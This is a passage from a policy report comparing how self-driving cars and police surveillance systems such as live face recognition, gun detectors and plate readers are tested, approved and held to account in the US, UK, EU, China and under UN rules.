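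Adding altered signs to the tests helps less than it seems to. If a company tries 300 and none fools the car, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of *similarly chosen* signs would. But an attacker doesn't choose signs at random. Even if each design had only a 1% chance of fooling the car and the results were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of finding one that worked within 100 attempts. A more informative result is how much time, skill and access to the software a capable team needed to fool the car, or had used when it gave up.

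### The law in early December 2026

Countries differ mainly in whether someone outside the company must approve a self-driving system before it drives on public roads.

| Place | Before release | State of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | No federal standard yet for how well a car drives itself |
| California | The state issues permits | In force |
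| European Union | An authority approves the vehicle type | In force since 2022 for fully automated vehicles |
| Countries applying UN Regulation 185 | An authority approves the vehicle type | Expected to take effect at the end of January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | The government authorizes the vehicle | Parliament passed the Act in 2024, but it is not fully in force |
| China | Vehicles must meet a mandatory national standard | Applies to new types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028 |

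#### The United States: reports and recalls

A company needs federal permission in advance only if its vehicle does not meet an existing safety standard, usually because it has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox received permission in July 2026 to deploy up to 2,500 such robotaxis a year for two years, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). NHTSA began work in March on a standard for automated driving. American law requires safety standards to be practicable and objective, which is difficult for a task as open-ended as driving.

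Most federal oversight therefore comes after release. An NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving level 2 driver assistance from June to December 2025. Follow-up with companies contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. In 2025 NHTSA dropped the reporting requirement for some kinds of crash that had seldom led to further action. The order doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so the 517 crashes can't be turned into a rate per mile. A draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would require quarterly mileage reports, according to FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026).

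A manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and must fix the vehicles for free. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. A weakness can lead to a recall before anyone exploits it to hurt people. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. So far, no manufacturer appears to have recalled cars over the risk that a printed pattern could fool their vision model.

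California fills part of the federal gap. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. Its Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. The state can restrict or suspend a permit, as it has done with both Cruise and Waymo. California's deployment rules have also required companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for resisting cyberattacks, intrusions and false control commands, but an altered road sign doesn't fit clearly into any of these categories.

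#### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the same requirements for automated driving in two legal forms. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the 1998 agreement has no such mutual recognition.

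UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would probably enter into force in about a month. But a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185, which then takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The global technical regulation doesn't bind carmakers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start putting it into national law, but may decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

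Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their test methods are credible, submit a safety case, and monitor and report how their cars perform after release. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, contrasts these requirements with a single performance threshold.

The car has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let each manufacturer explain how it makes this comparison and would not presume that any one approach is better. Two companies could therefore compare their cars with quite different drivers, and the approval authority would have to decide whether each choice was reasonable.

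#### Europe and China

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already gives the EU its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. UN regulations can enter the EU system as requirements or as alternatives to EU law, according to the European Commission (2025).

The EU's AI Act addresses stickers that fool a car's vision model more directly than any of the vehicle rules do. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable protection against inputs designed to make a model err, and it names adversarial examples. But most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars. The Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules, so the duty in Article 15 will bind carmakers only if the Commission includes it in those rules.

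The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. Each authorized vehicle must have a company that is legally responsible for how it drives, and people who give the government false or misleading safety information can be prosecuted. The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes rather than assign blame. The government has said it aims to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

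China helped write the UN rules and is adding more specific ones for levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, reports that China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721, on 30 July 2026. A level 3 car, for example, must bring itself to a state of minimal risk if the person in it doesn't take over when asked.

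### Is self-certification too weak?

Critics of self-certification object that the company designs the tests, runs them, interprets the results and declares its own car safe. An outside authority may see the evidence only after a crash. NHTSA also has fewer people to check that evidence, because its workforce fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). In June NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary program for evaluating self-driving vehicles. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses and entering closed lanes after the company installed fixes, which suggests that a company's own judgment of a fix isn't always enough.

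Defenders reply that detailed government tests go out of date. NHTSA wrote in the Federal Register (2026) that many of its standards suit the technology of the 1970s or 1980s. For example, the brake standard still requires a foot pedal, which makes little sense in a car without a driver. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA proposed changing this only in June. Companies can also design for a known test. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut their pollution only during them.

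A US rule from 2024 requires automatic emergency braking that works for pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight, although NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a later deadline. A car that hits the dummy in a fixed test clearly isn't ready for release, but one that stops for it may still miss a pedestrian like the woman pushing a bicycle.

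A fixed list of tests can't provide all the evidence, as the defenders argue, but the critics are right about who should judge it. Type approval in the EU and under the UN rules combines a flexible safety case with an authority that can reject it, which seems better than either extreme if the authority has enough skilled staff. The rules can also be changed, and GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two rounds of planned amendments to the UN rules, with final drafts due by January 2029.

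A US bill on driverless trucks would keep self-certification but require a safety case with a hazard analysis and a cybersecurity plan, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026), although the headline suggests that the full House passed it.

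The argument for outside judgment is even stronger for attacks. If a regulator published a fixed set of altered signs, companies would train on them, and passing the test would soon reveal little about how a car handles other altered signs. A useful test would need independent specialists who can invent new attacks for each car. They would also have to state how much time and access they had, so that the regulator could judge how strongly their failure to fool the car suggests that it resists attacks.

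## What must be shown before police or others may act on a surveillance system?

In most places, police can start using a surveillance system before any outside body has checked that it works on their streets with their watch list. Courts and police forces have set firmer rules on what officers may do after a match, but nearly all of these rules are about face recognition. Gun detectors and number-plate readers get much less scrutiny.

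### What laboratory tests measure

A police force that wants to buy face recognition software can start with NIST's tests. Developers submit their programs voluntarily, and NIST runs them on millions of photos that the developers have never seen. For searches, it measures how often a program misses someone who is in the database and how often it returns a candidate for someone who isn't. With good custody photos, the best programs find the right person well over 99% of the time. NIST doesn't approve or ban products, but some laws rely on its results. Virginia, for example, requires police to use software that has found the right person at least 98% of the time in a relevant NIST test.

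Two international standards describe how laboratories should run such tests. ISO/IEC 19795 covers accuracy. It distinguishes tests on stored images, staged trials with volunteers and measurements at a working site, because the same program can score differently in each. ISO/IEC 30107 covers presentation attacks, such as the photos and masks that liveness checks are meant to catch. Testers report the success rate of each kind of fake separately, and how often the system rejects a genuine face.

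Neither standard sets a pass mark. A good result applies only to the attacks the laboratory tried. If 150 attempts with one type of mask all fail, that mask's true success rate could still be about 2%, and a different mask might work every time.

### One program, two hit rates

Essex Police began using live face recognition in August 2024 and had used it 77 times by the end of August 2025. The force used software from the Israeli company Corsight but took its planned threshold from a laboratory test of NEC's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST held no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight had cited.

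Two independent tests of the Corsight software followed. University of Cambridge researchers sent actors past the force's cameras, as Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, describe. The other test is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). At the same threshold of 55, they found very different hit rates:

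| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Police vans in Chelmsford, 2025 | Recorded street footage from London and Cardiff, 2022 |
| Participants | 188 actors | 401 actors, extras and police cadets |
| Listed people recognized | 50.7% | 89% |

If 20 people on the watch list walk past, the system misses about ten of them at the first rate and about two at the second.

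The laboratory tested the system in easier conditions than police usually face. It filmed on sunny days and asked participants not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. It also took their watch-list photos on the day of filming, while photos on a real list may be years old. Even so, the hit rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. These conditions may explain part of the gap, but the two results alone can't show which of them mattered.

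The National Physical Laboratory reports one false alert per 5,700 people with a watch list of 18,000 images. It calculated this figure by running the test with 180,000 images, measuring a rate of 0.17%, and dividing by ten, which is a reasonable approximation when false alerts are rare. But the measured rate is uncertain because it came from just seven alerts involving three people. Its standard error of 0.13 percentage points is nearly as large as the rate itself.

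The size of the list can also decide whether the software counts as fair. At a threshold of 50, Black women had the highest false alert rate. With 18,000 images on the list, their rate would be about 0.27%, above the 0.1% limit the College of Policing suggested, so the laboratory judged the system inequitable. With 1,800 images, their rate would be about 0.027%, and the same software passed at the same threshold.

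At 55, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups, but with only three people falsely matched, it was very unlikely to detect one. In the Cambridge study, four of the six people misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the participants. If everyone had the same risk, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence of a difference, but Essex Police leaves it out when it says that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications.

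### Choosing a threshold

Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results. It then asked Paul Taylor, the national police chief scientific adviser, how to set the system's threshold. He advised against setting it below 50 in normal use, and against setting it above 55 because the system would miss more offenders. Lowering it to 51 would raise the hit rate by 1.7 percentage points and the false alert rate by 0.23 points, and he thought this trade-off was not necessarily worth it.

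A small example supports him. Suppose 10,000 people pass the cameras and ten of them are on a list of 18,000 images. With a list that size, lowering the threshold would raise the false alert rate by about 0.023 percentage points. On average, it would find 0.17 more of the ten and add about 2.3 false alerts, or roughly 14 for each extra person found.

By the same arithmetic, the case against a higher threshold is less clear. Raising the threshold from 55 to 60 would avoid between four and five false alerts for each additional listed person missed. Laboratory tests can't settle whether that is a good trade, because it depends on who is on the list. It might be a bad trade if the list contains violent offenders and a good one if it contains people who missed a court date for a minor offence.

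Essex Police resumed using the system in April 2026, with the threshold still at 55. It has since scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, with 57 arrests and no false matches, according to company figures in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the laboratory's rate, that many scans would produce about 62 false alerts with an 18,000-image list, or six with an 1,800-image list. Real use therefore seems to differ from the laboratory, with fewer hits in the Cambridge test and fewer false alerts in these deployments. Corsight may also have improved the software in the meantime. Officers intervened after 143 of the alerts, and the figures don't show how they resolved the other 30.

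The National Physical Laboratory left the officer's check out of its test, so the result doesn't measure how often police would stop the wrong person. It covers only one component of the system, as a detector's score on altered road signs does.

### Permission to switch it on

#### The European Union

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with a few exceptions. Police may still use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to respond to an imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat, or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow such use, and a judge or independent authority must approve each case, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. A British-style deployment, in which police scan a shopping street from a van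 against a watchlist of thousands, would probably not qualify.

Amendments in 2026 moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, which include identifying people by their faces at a distance. Makers of these systems will have to show suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against adversarial examples. If they follow recognized EU standards, they can assess their own product. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it.

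Two trained people will also have to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. But the Act lets EU or national law waive this rule for policing, migration and border control where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The rule could bind a shop more strictly than a police force, even though a police mistake can get someone detained. Two reviewers can also still get a match wrong, as the New Zealand supermarket trial showed.

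#### The United Kingdom

Essex Police acknowledge in their *LFR Legal Mandate* (2026) that live face recognition "is not subject to dedicated primary legislation". Police rely on their general powers and on data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled under these laws that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over who went on the watchlist and where the cameras went. The court also found that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias.

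Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood told a House of Lords committee that there is already a legal basis for police use of facial recognition, but that consistent use across 43 forces needs a more robust framework, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. About 18 forces were already using the technology in some form. In November 2026, the government promised a law and a watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Forces would need independent evidence that their software isn't biased and grounds to believe that wanted people may be in the area.

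Accounts of the watchdog's powers differ. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* describes a power to pause deployments. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* describes enforcement action that might lead to a court injunction. If the watchdog had to go to court, it would probably act more slowly, and police could keep using a faulty system during the case.

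Police and ministers argue that delaying the use of facial recognition cameras also harms people. The Metropolitan Police credits the cameras with more than 3,000 arrests in two years, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, calls the planned codes of practice inadequate because they offer little legal accountability when police break them. It wants the expansion halted until there are stronger rules.

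Twelve groups, including Big Brother Watch, would accept live use only for serious crime, threats to life, and searches for missing people or victims of kidnapping and trafficking, according to a statement reported in Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. Police would have to justify why each person on the list was likely to be at that location, and a judge or independent authority would have to approve each deployment. This would reduce the number of innocent people scanned for each correct alert, because police would scan only where they expected to find someone on the list. It would also prevent many of the arrests that forces cite, since some come from scanning a busy street with a long list.

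A watch list can also be faulty even if the software is good. Merseyside Police has avoided using face recognition because of concern about some 300,000 custody photos overdue for deletion, according to Biometric Update. Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* reports that Scotland's justice secretary says any police use must be lawful before it starts, and that Scottish police are at least two years from a workable business case.

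#### The United States

No U.S. federal law sets general conditions for police use of face recognition. In 2019, San Francisco banned its departments, including the police, from using it, and several other cities followed, though some later relaxed their rules. A 2020 Washington State law instead requires an agency to test the software in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects. Such a test could have revealed the gap between 89% and 50.7% before Essex's first deployment instead of after its 77th.

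### What a match can justify

Under Western Australia's police policy, a live face-match alert alone does not give officers grounds to arrest anyone or use their powers, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. Officers may still approach and talk to the person, and an identity card can often show whether the match is correct.

A search of recorded footage needs a stricter rule, because the software supplies the suspect's name. Detroit adopted such a rule in 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested. Detectives can't build a photo line-up on a face match alone. They also can't seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a witness picking the suspect from the line-up. They must document independent evidence and have a supervisor review it.

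In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky reached a similar conclusion about the US Constitution, writing that police may not arrest someone "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio over a fraudulent check after software matched a bank customer's face to his custody photo. The judge also denied the detective immunity at this stage of the lawsuit.

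Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the detective's department already had a policy that a face match couldn't establish probable cause without further investigation. In his warrant application, he wrote only that he had found the photo with "investigative tools". The judge saw good reason to think the warrant would not have been issued if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio.

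The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but doesn't decide who wins. The detective denies wrongdoing, and other courts don't have to follow a single trial judge. The ruling also leaves open what counts as corroboration. White's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* reports that in August 2025 another federal judge dismissed Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit over her arrest in Detroit. Police had put Woodruff in a line-up because of a face match, and the carjacking victim picked her. The judge found that Woodruff's lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Detroit's present rules would not accept that identification as independent evidence, but a court applying only the Constitution might.

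A judge can't weigh a face recognition match that police leave out of a warrant application. In a Cleveland murder case, detectives applied for a search warrant without disclosing that they had used face recognition or that it had returned other people besides the suspect. A judge compared the match to an anonymous tip and threw out the evidence, which included a gun, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. Prosecutors appealed. The case shows why police resist strict rules, since the ruling excluded what may have been important evidence. But the detectives might have kept that evidence if their application had explained where the name came from and what else pointed to the suspect.

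Eurasia Review proposes a useful test for any such case: removing the software's suggestion from the file and seeing what still connects the person to the crime. Apparently, very little else connected Angela Lipps, the Tennessee grandmother jailed over bank withdrawals in North Dakota, to the crime.

### Systems that police don't own

A rule for police purchases doesn't cover a casino's cameras. In 2023, the face recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. A police officer arrested Killinger even though his driver's license had his photo and a different name from the banned man's. The officer later testified that an arrest based on such a match needed corroboration and that there was none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The officer's department had no policy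 on face recognition.

Nobody outside the casino appears to have established how accurate the system was. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that the casino's security director put the share of false alerts at around 10%, while a former guard put it closer to 50%. The guard also described false matches with similarity scores of 100%. An officer who received one of those alerts would have had good reason to distrust it only if someone had told him what the score meant.

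US regulators can act against private companies over how they have used surveillance systems. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The agency alleged that Rite Aid hadn't tested the system's accuracy before installing it and that staff had followed and accused customers whom the system had wrongly flagged.

### Guns and number plates

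Camera-based gun detectors appear to have no public test comparable with NIST's tests of face recognition, so a school has to rely largely on the supplier's claims, its own trial or other customers' experience. Suppliers' claims can be wrong. In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which makes walk-through weapon scanners rather than camera software, of overstating what its scanners could detect. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. A gun detector that doesn't identify people also doesn't clearly fit any use on the AI Act's high-risk list, even though it can bring armed police to a child, as happened at Kenwood High School.

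Plate readers don't clearly fit that list either, but some US rules address their errors. Under a Virginia law that took effect in 2025, an alert alone doesn't justify stopping a vehicle. Officers must first confirm that the plate or vehicle matches the database entry, or have some other reason for the stop. Checking either the plate or the vehicle could have spared Denise Green from being stopped in her Lexus, which didn't match the stolen truck. San Francisco conceded that an unconfirmed alert wasn't enough for a stop, and the appeals court let Green's claim go to a jury.

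Police may need a warrant to search license plate reader records, even when the readings are correct. In October 2026 a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that a deputy had needed a warrant to search a month of location records for a driver's car, according to Police1's *When a license plate search becomes a tracking search*. The judge threw out the evidence obtained afterwards. KGOU's *Oklahoma federal judge rules deputy's unwarranted Flock camera searches violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that the case involved 91 pounds of methamphetamine. The ruling protects drivers' privacy but doesn't require anyone to show that the readers are accurate.

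### The security of the cameras

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network, including security cameras. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting, and they must give a first warning within 24 hours of learning about them. From December 2027, they will also have to sell products with secure default settings and normally provide security updates for at least five years. The Act also covers cloud services that a product needs in order to work, so it would probably apply to at least part of a system like Verkada's, which intruders entered through a support server.

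American rules focus more on who made the camera. A 2018 law stops federal agencies from buying certain video surveillance equipment from Chinese companies including Hikvision and Dahua, or from hiring contractors that use it. This reduces the risk that a foreign government could use a supplier to gain access, but it doesn't make other cameras secure. A ban based on the maker's nationality would not have prevented the breach of Verkada, an American company.

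### How this compares with driving

Self-driving cars face gaps in their own rules, but regulators have more ways to learn about a failure and make a company fix it.

| | Self-driving cars | Police surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | US companies must report certain crashes | No general duty to report false matches or wrongful stops in the US or UK |
| Recalls | US makers must fix safety defects, and NHTSA can order a recall | No comparable duty in the US or UK |
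| Independent investigator | The NTSB examines selected US crashes and publishes the causes | Courts, police watchdogs and local inspectors examine individual cases |
| Safety case | Required by the new UN rules | Forces typically write privacy and equality assessments instead |

The AI Act will narrow the first two gaps in Europe by requiring makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents and letting authorities withdraw unsafe products. Elsewhere, software with a known fault can stay in use for a long time. The Home Office has known since at least December 2025 that the Police National Database's search software can produce more false matches for Black and Asian people. It plans to make a replacement available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update. American carmakers, by comparison, must tell their regulator about a safety defect within five working days of finding it.

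Impact assessments are a poor substitute for a safety case because the two cover different things. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, audited Essex Police in November 2025 and gave its live face recognition a "reasonable" level of assurance. The rating was about the handling of personal data, so a system could receive it and still miss half the people on its watchlist. A safety case would have to connect the software's error rate, the size of the watchlist, the officer's check and the action that follows, with evidence for each.

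Police can fairly object that an alert is only a prompt, since an officer can look at the picture, ask a question and walk away, whereas a car that misperceives a pedestrian may hit her before anyone can intervene. The president of Corsight, a supplier, similarly says its results in Essex show that the technology makes police action more effective and more proportionate. Both arguments have some force for live alerts but are weaker for searches of recorded footage, where several people had time to check a match and still made the arrest.

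An independent investigator could probably start with a small staff. By April 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union had counted 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches, few enough for one team to examine them all. But most of those cases are known because the person arrested found a lawyer or a journalist. Unless police had to report such arrests, the investigator would have no way to find the others.
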